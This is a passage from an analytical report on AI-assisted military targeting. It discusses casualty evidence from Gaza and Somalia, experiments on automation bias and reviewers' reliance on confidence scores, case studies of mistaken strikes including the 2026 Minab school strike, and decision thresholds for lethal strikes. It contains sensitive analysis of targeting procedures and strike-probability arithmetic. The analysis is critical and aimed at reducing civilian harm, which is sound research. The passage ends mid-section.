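These benefits depend on the quality of the civilian estimates. According to RUSI's commentary, there is no reason to doubt Israel's estimates, but a soldier's account to the Post gives reason to doubt them. For about 50 buildings in northern Gaza, his unit used software that compared the number of people in a district, estimated from phones connected to a nearby mast, with the number who normally lived there. If the first number was 25 percent or less of the second, the software showed a green light and the target could go to a commander.

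If everyone in the district is still at home but four in five phones have run out of power, the software calculates that 20 percent of the people remain and shows green. This happens even if it correctly allows for children and others who never had a phone. The error was foreseeable because Israel had cut power lines to Gaza. The soldier thought calling residents would have been more accurate, though much slower.

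The two sides also tend to measure different things: advocates usually look at the accuracy of each strike, while critics often look at total civilian deaths. Both can be right. If Maven had halved the earlier death rate in Somalia to about 0.2 civilians per strike, 153 strikes would still have killed about 30 civilians, more than the 25 killed by 64 strikes. Blaise Misztal, of the Jewish Institute for National Security of America, argues that finding enemy weapons faster shortens a war and so reduces casualties. That could outweigh the effect of more strikes, but it can't be tested with the figures from Gaza and Somalia.

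In Gaza, as in Somalia, looser rules coincided with greater use of AI. Kingsley (2024) reports in *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* that an order on October 7, 2023 allowed officers to endanger up to 20 civilians in each airstrike. A high death toll under such an order is poor evidence about whether the software was accurate or protected anyone.

### What observational figures can show

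Casualty counts from a war can establish a minimum level of harm, show that an official total is too low, and cast doubt on claims of a large benefit. If Maven had made strikes in Somalia much safer, deaths per strike should have fallen, unless the looser rules cancelled out the improvement. Deaths per strike did not fall, so a claim that Maven had a large benefit needs evidence of how many more civilians would have died without it.

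Armed forces could learn much more from their own records. For each strike, they would need to store whether a model flagged the target, the score it gave, the threshold in use and what investigators later found at the site. Analysts could then group the strikes by score and measure calibration as they would in a test. They would also need to check some of the people and objects that were flagged but not attacked, because commanders probably strike the more convincing targets first.

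Assessments made after a strike are the data most likely to be missing. RUSI's commentary cites +972 Magazine's claim that the Israeli army stopped assessing damage after strikes on junior militants, who made up most of Lavender's list. *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (2026) reports that US Africa Command stopped releasing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm for Somalia in 2025. The command carried out at least 104 strikes there in 2026 by December 1.

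## Experiments with people who receive AI target advice

Armed forces generally have a person review a targeting model's output before an attack, so a confident error leads to a strike only if the reviewer accepts it. Reviewers can err through automation bias, which is relying on a machine's advice more than its accuracy warrants, or through algorithm aversion, which is rejecting a machine's advice even when it is better than their own judgement. Two experiments on identifying targets seem to disagree about how common automation bias is.

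### A simulated drone mission with random advice

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), 135 students played the operator of an armed drone at 12 destinations. At each destination, the student saw eight aerial pictures for 0.65 seconds each, four marked with a symbol for enemies and four with a symbol for civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and the student had to recall which symbol it had carried and rate their confidence from 0 to 100. A humanlike robot, which had said when it introduced itself that it could make mistakes, then gave its opinion. The student could change their answer before choosing whether to fire a missile.

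The robot disagreed with half of the students' answers, chosen at random. When it disagreed, the students reversed their identification in 58.3 percent of cases, and their accuracy fell from 72.1 to 53.8 percent. In a second experiment, with 423 American adults online, people reversed their identification in 67.3 percent of cases, and accuracy fell from 65.0 percent to 41.3 percent, below the 50 percent expected from guessing.

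These falls in accuracy cover only the trials where the robot disagreed. When it agreed, people almost never changed their answer, so the students' accuracy over all trials fell less, from about 72 to 63 percent. The robot's disagreements were wrong more often than right. If a student is right 72 percent of the time and the robot contradicts answers at random, about 72 percent of its contradictions are wrong.

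Students who switched to the robot's answer had been less sure of their first answer (49 out of 100 on average) than those who kept theirs (66). Their confidence stayed about the same after they switched, so they seem to have deferred without being convinced. When the robot agreed with students, their confidence rose by 16 points, although its agreement carried no information. A commander who asks how sure an analyst is after the analyst has seen the model's label may therefore be counting that label twice.

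The robot's humanlike behaviour explains little of people's tendency to reverse their decisions. In the second experiment, people who received advice from a plain machine that showed its answers in a text box reversed their decisions in 65 percent of disagreements, compared with 68 percent for the humanoid.

Holbrook and colleagues point out that their task does not resemble real military procedures and that future studies should include people with relevant expertise. They also made the task hard enough to leave people unsure, and the symbol was gone by the time the robot spoke, so the experiment measures how readily people defer when they are uncertain and can't look again.

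*People Copy the Actions of Artificial Intelligence* (Klichowski, 2020) found similar deference with a weaker design. People in an online test saw how many Facebook friends six strangers had and how often each posted, and had to guess which one was a terrorist. Two of the six were average in both respects, and almost nobody chose either of them without advice. Of the people who read that an AI system had picked one of these two, 35 percent made the same choice. The task had no right answer, and Klichowski did not test whether people would have followed a human adviser as readily.

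### West Point cadets and the public

Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, got a more reassuring result from 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries, who were all aged 25 or under and had some university education.

Participants had to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the taper of the wings and the shape of the wing tips and tail. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten test rounds with a limit of 10 or 7 seconds. After most answers, they received a recommendation from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could keep or change their answer. The adviser had either "undergone extensive testing and training" or was "still undergoing testing". The study calls these high and low confidence, but these labels describe the adviser as a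 whole, and no individual recommendation came with a confidence score.

Cadets changed their answer 8.5 percent of the time when the adviser was described as fully tested and 4.6 percent when it was described as still in testing. For the public, the figures were nearly the same, at 11.7 and 11.4 percent. These rates combine right and wrong advice, so they can't show whether the "high confidence" description led cadets to accept more errors. Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust. Giving more weight to a tested system would be sensible in real life, but in this experiment the description was no guide to accuracy, because both kinds of adviser were wrong about half the time.

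The researchers measured automation bias using trials with AI advice from the five easier rounds, where the picture contained enough detail to determine the answer. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 20 of 516 trials (3.9 percent), and the public did so in 143 of 1,592 (9.0 percent). About half of those trials involved correct advice, which could not cause this error. Among trials with wrong advice, the rates were 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public, after adjusting for differences between the groups.

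The cadets knew more about AI than the public did and were more sceptical of the idea that it is more accurate than people. They also got 77 percent of the practice rounds right. The public got 52 percent, barely better than guessing between two options, so they had little to lose by taking advice.

However, none of these advantages explains the gap statistically. Once the analysis controlled for group, neither AI knowledge, trust in AI nor practice accuracy predicted who would follow wrong advice. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI made the difference, but say they can't prove it. The cadets took the test in 2025, three years after the public, and fewer than half of those invited completed it. They were students with an average age of about 23, so the result may not hold for experienced officers or for analysts who review targets all day.

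An earlier paper, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), analyzed the full public sample of 9,000 adults. It estimated that people with the least background in AI switched answers after AI advice 20 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for those with a moderate background and 16 percent for those with the most. If background causes this pattern, a short introductory course could make reviewers more reliant on a model.

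### Rejecting good advice

Algorithm aversion can also kill people. Kahn and colleagues cite the crew of the USS Vincennes, who shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 despite correct information from their combat system. They report that in the aircraft experiment, cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44 percent of trials and the public in 45 percent, and they conclude that aversion was much more common than automation bias.

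The counts make this conclusion doubtful. The 44 percent for cadets is 229 of 516 trials. Only about half the advice was correct, so for the conclusion to hold, cadets would have had to reject nearly nine in ten correct recommendations, even though they had got most of the practice rounds right on their own. Most likely, the 229 include trials in which a cadet's first answer already matched the advice, leaving nothing to change.

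Other experiments show more clearly that people can underuse accurate advice. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered 37 percent of difficult questions correctly on their own and 50 percent after seeing an AI model's answers. They knew that the model had been right about 76 percent of the time, and they would have done much better by accepting all its answers. The surer they were of their first answer, the less likely they were to accept a conflicting one. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (Love, Gronau and colleagues, 2024) describes an older study closer to targeting, in which people searching photographs for a camouflaged soldier preferred their own judgement to that of a more accurate decision aid.

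Love and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 89 people estimated the proportions of two colours on a screen and then saw a machine's estimate. Most moved their own estimate part of the way towards the machine's. Someone reviewing targets usually can't compromise like this, because they must either accept or reject the label.

### Why the two target experiments differ

| | Holbrook and colleagues | Kahn and colleagues |
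|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 students; 423 US adults | 236 cadets; 702 young adults |
| Time | Pictures flash past; no limit on answering | 10 or 7 seconds per aircraft |
| Feedback | None | In practice rounds only |
| Advice | Random | Random |
| Evidence | Symbol no longer visible | Enough detail in easier rounds |
| Followed the advice | 58% and 67% of disagreements | 8% (cadets) and 18% (public) of wrong advice |

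The percentages in the last row have different bases. Holbrook and colleagues counted only cases where the AI disagreed with the person's first answer. The aircraft experiment counted all wrong advice, including advice that matched a wrong first answer and so gave the person no reason to switch. If first answers were as accurate as in the practice rounds, wrong advice contradicted the cadets 77 percent of the time and the public 52 percent. The cadets then switched in about 11 percent of those disagreements and the public in about 35 percent. These figures are rough because the test rounds were harder than the practice rounds, but they bring the public's rate much closer to the rate in the drone experiment.

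People in the aircraft experiment had more reason to trust themselves, which may explain the remaining difference. They had practised with feedback, and the easier pictures showed what they needed to see. Horowitz and Kahn found that people who got every practice round right switched after AI advice about 18 percent of the time, compared with over 25 percent for those who got none right. Time pressure can't explain the difference between the experiments, since the people with a strict time limit deferred less, and neither can the quality of the advice, which carried no information in either experiment. Neither experiment varied practice, feedback and visible evidence separately, so the explanation based on self-trust remains a plausible guess.

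If that is correct, a reviewer's chance of catching a confident error depends heavily on having evidence other than the model's answer. An analyst looking at a sharp image of a truck labelled "launcher" is in much the same position as the cadets. An officer who sees only that software has given a stranger a high score is more like the students with the robot, especially if the review takes about 20 seconds, as one Israeli officer described.

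### How a displayed score affects the reviewer

Unlike the two target experiments, a civilian study by Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, put a numerical confidence score on each piece of advice. Its 126 participants guessed which of three cities a photograph showed, saw an AI model's answer and stated confidence, and then made a final choice. The model was right 70 percent of the time in every group, but its average stated confidence was 60, 70 or 80 percent, depending on the group.

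| | Calibrated model (70%) | Overconfident model (80%) |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption of advice | 57% | 70% |
| Misuse (adopting wrong advice) | 28% | 41% |
| Gain in accuracy from advice | 12 points | 7 points |

People lost much of the benefit of the advice when the model was overconfident by just 10 points, and only 26 percent of those who used the overconfident model noticed that anything was wrong. Much greater overconfidence, like that of the Air Force program in the 2021 test, might be easier to notice, but only if the reviewer learns which answers were wrong.

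In a second experiment, Li, Yang and colleagues told another 126 people whether their model was overconfident, underconfident or calibrated, and gave them feedback on practice answers. Of those with the overconfident model, 74 percent now recognised the problem, and they followed wrong advice less often. But they also trusted the model's answers less in general and rejected more of the right ones, so their results with it did not improve.

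Longer practice may work better. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, asked 200 people to judge from a model's stated confidence alone whether each of 50 answers was right, and told them after each judgment whether the answer was right. With an overconfident model, people judged 55 percent of the first ten answers correctly and 87 percent of the last ten. They had learned that when this model stated 70 percent confidence, its answer was usually wrong. When the researchers reversed the pattern so that high confidence went with wrong answers, 44 percent of people failed to adapt.

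This kind of learning requires prompt and reliable feedback, which reviewers seldom get in war. It also works only to the extent that the scores separate right answers from wrong ones. They did so very well in the experiment, where someone who read the scores perfectly could have reached 97 percent. But a fuel truck marked "launcher, 0.97" has the same score as many real launchers, so no amount of practice with the scores would help a reviewer catch this error.

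Showing a model's confidence is most useful when its errors have low confidence scores. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), a study of breast cancer diagnosis, found that people trusted and agreed with the software less when its confidence was low, and took longer to make a diagnosis. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), showing the model's confidence helped people follow it when it was right and rely on it less when it was wrong. By the same logic, a high score gives a reviewer a reason to move on quickly, which is harmful if the answer is wrong.

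According to *As Confidence Aligns* (2025), people's confidence in their own judgement moves towards the confidence that the model displays. This worsened calibration for people who were overconfident, but less so than the model. An overconfident detector could therefore make analysts overconfident, and a second reviewer who relies on the first analyst's confidence would have no independent check.

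### More accurate models and less careful reviewers

A better model makes fewer errors, but the people reviewing its output may catch a smaller share of them. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Checking is tedious, and a reviewer who found no errors in the last hundred labels has little reason to study the next one closely.

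Suppose, with invented numbers, that a detector mislabels 200 of 1,000 objects and its reviewers catch 150 of the errors, leaving 50. A better detector mislabels only 20, but its reviewers check less carefully and catch just 5, leaving 15. The better detector is still safer, but a planner who assumed that reviewers would keep catching three-quarters of the errors would expect 5 to remain instead of 15.

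The same thing could happen within the output of a single detector. If labels with a confidence above 0.9 are nearly always right, reviewers will probably spend their limited time on the doubtful ones. This is sensible, but it means that confident errors get the least scrutiny. One remedy would be to add known errors with high confidence scores to the review queue and measure how many the reviewers catch.

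### Experts doing their own work

Most experiments on automation bias use students or paid online workers, who have little reason to check carefully. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) compared nine studies that found automation bias with four that did not. In all four, experts did tasks that matched their real work. Some studies did find automation bias in experts doing such tasks, but the evidence was much weaker.

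Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that much of the bias in other studies comes from participants who have no stake in the result. If so, targeting analysts may be less biased, because they are trained and know that mistakes can kill. However, the comparison covers only 13 studies, which differed in many other ways, including the difficulty of the task. They also note that tiring visual work can lead people to look only at what the AI has highlighted. Searching satellite images for hours is this kind of work, and an expert who looks only at the highlighted areas will not find a missile launcher that the AI missed.

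### Reviewers who learn the model's errors

Working with a model can also change how people judge without it. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, had psychology students diagnose an invented disease from images of tissue made up of dark and light cells. For half the students, a sample was positive if it had more dark cells than light ones, and for the other half it was the reverse. A fictitious AI system gave the right answer for 50 of 60 samples but was wrong about all ten of one type, in which the cells were split 40 to 60.

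Students who received the AI's advice misclassified an average of 2.2 of those ten samples, compared with 0.7 for students without it. They rejected most of the wrong advice but made about three times as many errors as they probably would have made alone. In a second experiment with 199 people, those who had worked with the AI then classified 25 samples without it and continued to make the same errors as the AI.

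People would find random errors hard to learn this way, but a detector that has learned a shortcut repeats the same error whenever the same cue appears. Analysts who see hundreds of trucks on sand labelled as launchers might start to make the same mistake. If developers then use these analysts' decisions to improve the detector, as they do in the US airborne corps, the error could enter the next version's training data.

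## Case reports of mistaken attacks

Researchers running an experiment know what the machine reported and whether it was right, but investigators of a real attack have to work out both from recordings, witnesses and wreckage. Governments may also keep the findings secret. In one of the best-documented cases, the machine's data were correct and the crew misread them.

### The USS Vincennes, 1988

On July 3, 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airport. The cruiser's crew mistook it for an Iranian F-14 fighter coming to attack them. About seven minutes after take-off, they shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard.

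Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the US Navy's inquiry into the USS Vincennes's 1988 shootdown of Iran Air Flight 655. Data recorded by the ship's Aegis combat system showed the aircraft climbing steadily and sending a civilian transponder code. But console operators had called out that it was descending, and one had reported a military code associated with Iran's F-14s. The inquiry suggested that this code came from another aircraft at Bandar Abbas, because the operator had not moved his equipment's range setting to follow the airliner. It found that Aegis had worked as designed, and that stress and the expectation of an attack had probably distorted how the crew read the data.

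Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis identified the plane as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected this output. But the inquiry found that Aegis measured the plane's height, speed and position, and that people decided what it was. The men who reported a descent seem to have misread the numbers rather than disbelieved them. The ship's large screens did not show altitude, so the crew had to read it from small displays. The case is therefore weaker evidence of algorithm aversion than Kahn and colleagues suggest, and better evidence that a correct measurement is of little use if a frightened crew can't take it in.

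### Patriot batteries in the invasion of Iraq, 2003

The crew of a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado on March 23, 2003 because they trusted a display that wrongly identified it as a missile. Patriot's software classifies objects on its radar by features such as speed, height and flight path. The Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait, and its flight fitted the rules for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, so the display showed a missile coming at the battery. The crew sent an electronic query and got no friendly reply, probably because the aircraft's identification equipment had failed. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence.

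The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry found that the rules covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just the types that Iraq might have had. The designers had in effect set a low threshold for classifying something as a missile, and a jet coming in to land could meet it. The battery also had to relay its messages to headquarters through a neighbouring unit, so it had a poorer picture of the airspace than it should have had.

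On April 2, 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot after the system mistook the jet for a ballistic missile. A 2005 review by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, noted that Patriot worked largely automatically and that operators had learned to trust its software. This approach would suit a heavy missile attack, but Patriot units engaged only nine ballistic missiles in the campaign, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties.

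Friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to 1. Because several batteries could detect each flight, the board estimated that Patriot units had millions of opportunities to misclassify a friendly aircraft. If software wrongly labels one friendly aircraft in 500,000 as a missile, an error rate too low to detect in any test of practical size, a million observations will produce about two such errors.

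### Barisha, 2019

A correct detection can also contribute to a mistaken attack. In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Shabibi describes what happened about 300 metres away, where a farm worker named Barakat was travelling home from an olive press with two friends. Most US surveillance was directed at the compound. Maven's image recognition detected the men's vehicle, which people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Helicopters fired on the vehicle, killing Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. Barakat lost his right arm.

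There was a vehicle, so a standard test would count this detection as a success. But the label "vehicle", even with a confidence of 0.99, does not indicate whether the people inside are fighters or labourers on their way home. Someone had to decide that, and if Barakat's account is right, they decided wrongly. The public record doesn't show what label or score the detector gave, whether the commander saw it, or what other information the commander had.

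The US military rejected Barakat's claim. It opened a second review after an investigation by the broadcaster NPR but never released the results. Maven's part in the attack became public only in 2026, in Katrina Manson's book on the programme, so the claim that software found the vehicle relies on a single account. If that account is correct, better detection created a problem that accuracy figures don't measure. A more sensitive detector gives a commander more objects to judge, and during a raid there may be only seconds for each.

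### The school in Minab, 2026

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. The strike came at around 10:45 a.m., according to a Washington Post report in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

The evidence points strongly to a US strike, although the United States has not formally accepted responsibility and President Trump blamed Iran in March. Just Security identifies the weapon as a Tomahawk cruise missile, which no other country in the war is known to have. A video from that day shows a Tomahawk hitting the naval base next to the school, and experts found that photographs of missile fragments were consistent with one.

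The school building had once been part of the base, which belongs to Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. Air Force Times reports that, according to Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images, a wall separated the two sites at some point between 2013 and 2016. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) describes a 2018 image that shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. The school also had a website and appeared on Google Maps, but US databases still listed the building as a Revolutionary Guard facility.

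At least one US government analyst noticed the change, in 2019, and recorded it in a digital intelligence tool. That tool was not linked to the official database the military uses to develop targets, so the note never reached the people who planned the strike. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on reporting by the Los Angeles Times, adds that the building came up for review several times and nobody corrected the entry.

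The imagery used for the target was reportedly seven years old, but its age can't be the whole explanation, because an image from about 2019 should already have shown the wall and the playground. Either nobody examined the image closely, or the label came from an even older image and later reviewers didn't correct it.

The database makes such errors likely. It dates from the 1980s and depends heavily on people typing in changes, and its automated replacement is years behind schedule. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to it. The site was also a low priority. The New York Times (2026) reported that the Defense Intelligence Agency, which is responsible for the database, had focused more on Iran's missiles and on countries such as China than on Iran's navy.

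### Checks that missed the school

A fixed target chosen in advance normally goes through several checks before an attack. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes these checks, based on interviews with former military leaders. Central Command keeps a list of targets that the US has compiled over decades, and military lawyers examine it. Reviewers look at each target again in the last day or two before a strike. If they notice something odd, they can ask for software that compares old and new satellite images pixel by pixel.

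The weakness of this procedure is that the software looks for changes only if a person notices something and asks for a comparison. A reviewer who has only an old image and an old label has little reason to ask. It is unclear whether anyone asked for one for the Minab site.

US procedure also includes an optional step, target vetting, to check whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable to skip vetting for strikes on the first day of a campaign, but nobody has established publicly whether Central Command carried it out. If it did, the vetting missed a school that had its own website.

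There may also have been explicit warnings. *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, a July 2026 CNN report by Cohen, says that senior commanders bypassed notices in important databases that the intelligence on possible targets was severely out of date. Two of CNN's sources said the commanders did this for "expediency", because they were rushing to supply targets for the start of the war.

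US and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and Bloomberg's sources said this pace left less time for confirmation. Rechecking the targets was probably still feasible. If it took half an hour to compare each site with a recent image and search for it online, 1,000 targets would take 500 hours, or one eight-hour shift for about 63 analysts. According to Albergotti, thousands of people help build US target lists.

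The Pentagon's teams for preventing civilian harm had shrunk by about 90 percent, to fewer than 20 people, and Central Command's own team had gone from ten people to one. According to Torpey, no one on these teams reviewed the Minab site before the missiles were launched.

### Maven's part in the strike

Published accounts differ on how much AI was to blame. In March, Albergotti's sources attributed the deaths to the people who collect intelligence and analyse satellite images. He argued that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since software can compare images and search public records faster than analysts. The same month, Gizmodo cited anonymous officials who told The New York Times that AI was an "unlikely" cause.

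Bloomberg published a different account in September, citing officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review. As Torpey summarises it, these officials named three failures: bad intelligence, outdated satellite imagery and too much reliance on Maven. Staff had put the Minab record into Maven with other candidates, and Maven recommended the site as a target for the first day. Maven had cut the time spent on target lists from hours to minutes. Some users expected it to flag old records or contradictions in the intelligence, though it isn't clear why.

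The two accounts are mostly compatible. Albergotti explains how a false label got into the record, and Bloomberg's sources explain why nobody removed it. Albergotti's claim that AI would probably have avoided the mistake is harder to accept after September, because AI-enabled software processed the record and still recommended the site. Image comparison or a web search could well have exposed the error, but only if someone had set up the software to run them on every target.

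Bloomberg's sources knew the review but were anonymous, and its focus on overreliance on software takes some attention away from the commanders who reportedly ignored warnings. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports former officials' view that the AI systems in the war largely did what their developers had programmed them to do. That is compatible with overreliance, because the users' mistake was to expect a check that the system did not perform.

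If some of Central Command's staff took the lack of a warning from Maven as a sign that a record was current, they made an error of omission, meaning they failed to act because the machine raised no alarm. Kahn and colleagues distinguish such errors from accepting a machine's wrong answer, which is the error in most experiments on automation bias. A confidence score for each detection would not have corrected the staff's error.

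Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government has primary responsibility for the data. This may settle who was responsible under the contract, but not whether Palantir or the Pentagon had made clear to users what Maven did not check. The public accounts don't describe the users' training.

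### A correct detection of a wrongly recorded building

No published account reports that a detector mislabelled the school. The error came from the record, and it could have led to the same strike even if every image model in the system had been perfect.

Even if a calibrated detector had correctly labelled the site "building", software would still have matched it to the database entry for a Revolutionary Guard facility. The error was in that entry, not in the detector's output, so temperature scaling, an ensemble or abstention would not have helped.

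A probability for the record itself would have been more useful. Suppose, with an invented rate, that 2 percent of military buildings pass into civilian use each year. The chance that a record is still right after seven years is then:

0.98^7 ≈ 0.87

Out of 1,000 targets with records of that age, about 130 would no longer be military sites. A planner who saw a probability of 0.87 next to a target, instead of only the label "Revolutionary Guard facility", would have a reason to order a new image. The military could estimate the real rate at which sites stop being military by re-examining a random sample of old records, though the rate would probably differ between kinds of site, such as missile bases and buildings at the edge of a town.

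Such a number might still not have prevented the strike at Minab. If CNN's sources are right, the databases already contained warnings about old intelligence and commanders went ahead anyway. A well-calibrated warning prevents a strike only if the people who approve targets have time to act on it and are willing to.

### The unreleased investigation

Some Pentagon staff knew within hours that US forces had hit the school, according to Bloomberg's sources. Within a week, the first two stages of the standard damage assessment had pointed to US responsibility. Cohen reports that the third stage, in which analysts usually review all the relevant images and intelligence, had not begun by early July. A US official told CNN that a separate investigation had replaced it, but another source told CNN that both could have gone ahead at the same time.

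A general from outside Central Command led that investigation and submitted findings in April. Central Command has held the report since. The official said the delay was because the failures went back years and involved many layers of possible missteps, which needed further study. In July, members of Congress publicly demanded the findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The findings were still unpublished on October 23, when EconoTimes published *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

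A United Nations fact-finding mission reported in September that it had found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack, by acting recklessly and failing to do everything feasible to verify the target. The Defense Department declined to comment on the report.

Estimates of the number of dead vary with the source and the date:

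| Origin of the figure | People killed | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian state media | 182 (168 children, 14 adults) | Cohen |
| Washington Post, March | at least 175 | The Philadelphia Inquirer |
| UN and Iranian officials, March | at least 168, over 100 of them under 12 | Air Force Times |
| UN fact-finding mission, September | 157 | EconoTimes |
| No source named, September | more than 150, including at least 123 children | Torpey |

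The number 168 appears both as a count of children killed and as a minimum for all deaths, so some reports may have confused the two. Only the UN mission's figure in the table comes from a published inquiry. Even that figure is far higher than the toll of any other strike in this section except the one by the Vincennes.

The secrecy limits what anyone can conclude about Maven. The US Navy released a version of its Vincennes inquiry within two months, including data from the ship's recordings. For Minab, outsiders have no log of what Maven displayed, how it ranked the school, or how long anyone looked at the entry. The claims about overreliance come from officials describing a report they can't show.

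### Changes at Central Command

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to the Maven Smart System, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which summarises Bloomberg's reporting. The software can now recheck the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. Central Command has also added more public information to the process and tightened the rules for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

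These changes address the error at Minab more directly than a better detector would. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the new features had already caught some anomalies. Judging how good the features are would also require knowing how many outdated records they examined and missed. The military could measure this by adding records it knows are false and counting how many the software flags.

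The new checks could also increase reliance on the software. Suppose Maven examines 100 outdated records and flags 80. The other 20 would then appear to have passed a check, and users who once wrongly believed that Maven looked for old records would have a better reason to trust the records it doesn't flag.

Maven also can't correct the official database by itself. If an analyst sees a warning in Maven and drops the target without updating the database, the false entry remains for the next user. The 2019 note failed for much the same reason.

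### How often such errors happen

Four chosen cases can't show how common mistaken attacks are. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) reports that the US carried out 13,500 strikes in Iran, almost all of them supported by Maven. If the Minab strike were the only one based on a false record, the error rate would be 1 in 13,500. A rate of 1 percent would mean 135 such strikes. Either rate is consistent with a single notorious case, because a strike on an empty warehouse listed as a barracks may never make the news.

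Mistakes come to light when somebody can prove them. An airliner has a passenger list, and an air force notices when its own jet doesn't return. The Minab school had pupils' families, a website and years of satellite images. When a man dies alone on a road, there may be nobody who can show that he was a civilian. Even when a strike is well known, AI's part in it may stay hidden for years, as it did at Barisha.

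The cases also can't show whether AI makes such mistakes more frequent. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) discusses Minab alongside two earlier US strikes in Afghanistan. One killed at least 42 people at a medical facility in 2015, and the other killed ten civilians, seven of them children, in 2021 after US forces misidentified them. As in Somalia, only a comparison of similar strikes with and without AI could answer this question.

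Errors caught in time are even harder to count. Torpey mentions one that became public in September 2026. A special operations analyst used a chatbot, which wrongly reported that a Chinese-flagged ship in the Middle East was carrying nuclear weapon components to Iran. The US military nearly boarded the ship. Unlike the error at Minab, this was a hallucination. It would not appear in any count of casualties because it ended without an attack.

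## Why a confident error costs more when the decision cannot be undone

If US forces had boarded the Chinese-flagged ship and found no weapon parts, they could have apologised and left, but a missile strike on the wrong building cannot be undone. The argument that this difference should change how armed forces use a model's stated confidence rests partly on simple arithmetic and partly on disputed judgements about how bad each kind of error is.

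### How sure is sure enough

Suppose that a commander can strike an object or hold fire. Let p be the probability that the object is a real target, L_w the loss from a wrong strike and L_m the loss from missing a real target. If correct decisions cost nothing, striking has an expected loss of (1 − p) × L_w and holding fire has an expected loss of p × L_m. Striking is the better choice only if:

(1 − p) × L_w < p × L_m

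which rearranges to:

p > L_w / (L_w + L_m)

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derived a general form of this rule for classifiers when some errors are worse than others. In one of his examples, a bank refuses a large credit card payment even though it is probably legitimate, because approving a fraudulent payment would cost the bank much more than refusing a legitimate one.

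If a wrong strike and a missed target are equally bad, the probability threshold for a strike is 0.5. It rises to 0.8 if a wrong strike is 4 times as bad, to 0.95 if it is 19 times as bad and to 0.99 if it is 99 times as bad.

Irreversibility matters because it increases L_w. Soldiers who detain the wrong man can release him, so the loss depends partly on how soon they discover the mistake. If they kill him, discovering the mistake doesn't reduce the loss.

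Suppose that striking the wrong object has a loss (L_w) of 19 and failing to strike a real launcher has a loss (L_m) of 1, so striking is justified only if the probability that the object is a launcher is above 0.95. A detector labels an object "launcher, 0.97", but only 80 percent of objects with that score are launchers. If the score were accurate, striking would have an expected loss of 0.57 (0.03 × 19) and holding fire 0.97, so striking would be right. At the true probability, striking has an expected loss of 3.8 (0.20 × 19) and holding fire only 0.8.

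If a wrong strike and a wrong decision to hold fire were equally bad, the same overconfidence would have done no harm, because 0.97 and 0.80 are both above the 0.5 threshold. When a wrong strike is much worse, the threshold rises into the range of confidence scores that an overconfident model gives to many of its errors.

The losses vary from case to case, and nobody knows them exactly. RAND's *Trying to Forestall the Next Civilian Casualty Horror* (2022) describes the August 2021 drone strike in Afghanistan, in which the US military mistook an aid worker for an Islamic State fighter and did not see children who were outside the frame of the drone's video. If people out of view raise L_w from 19 to 190, the threshold rises from 0.95 to 0.995.

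Elkan also warns against measuring costs from different baselines. For example, a planner might count the deaths a launcher could cause as a cost of holding fire and again as a benefit of striking. Counting them twice doubles L_m and lowers the threshold from 0.95 to 0.90.

### The value of waiting

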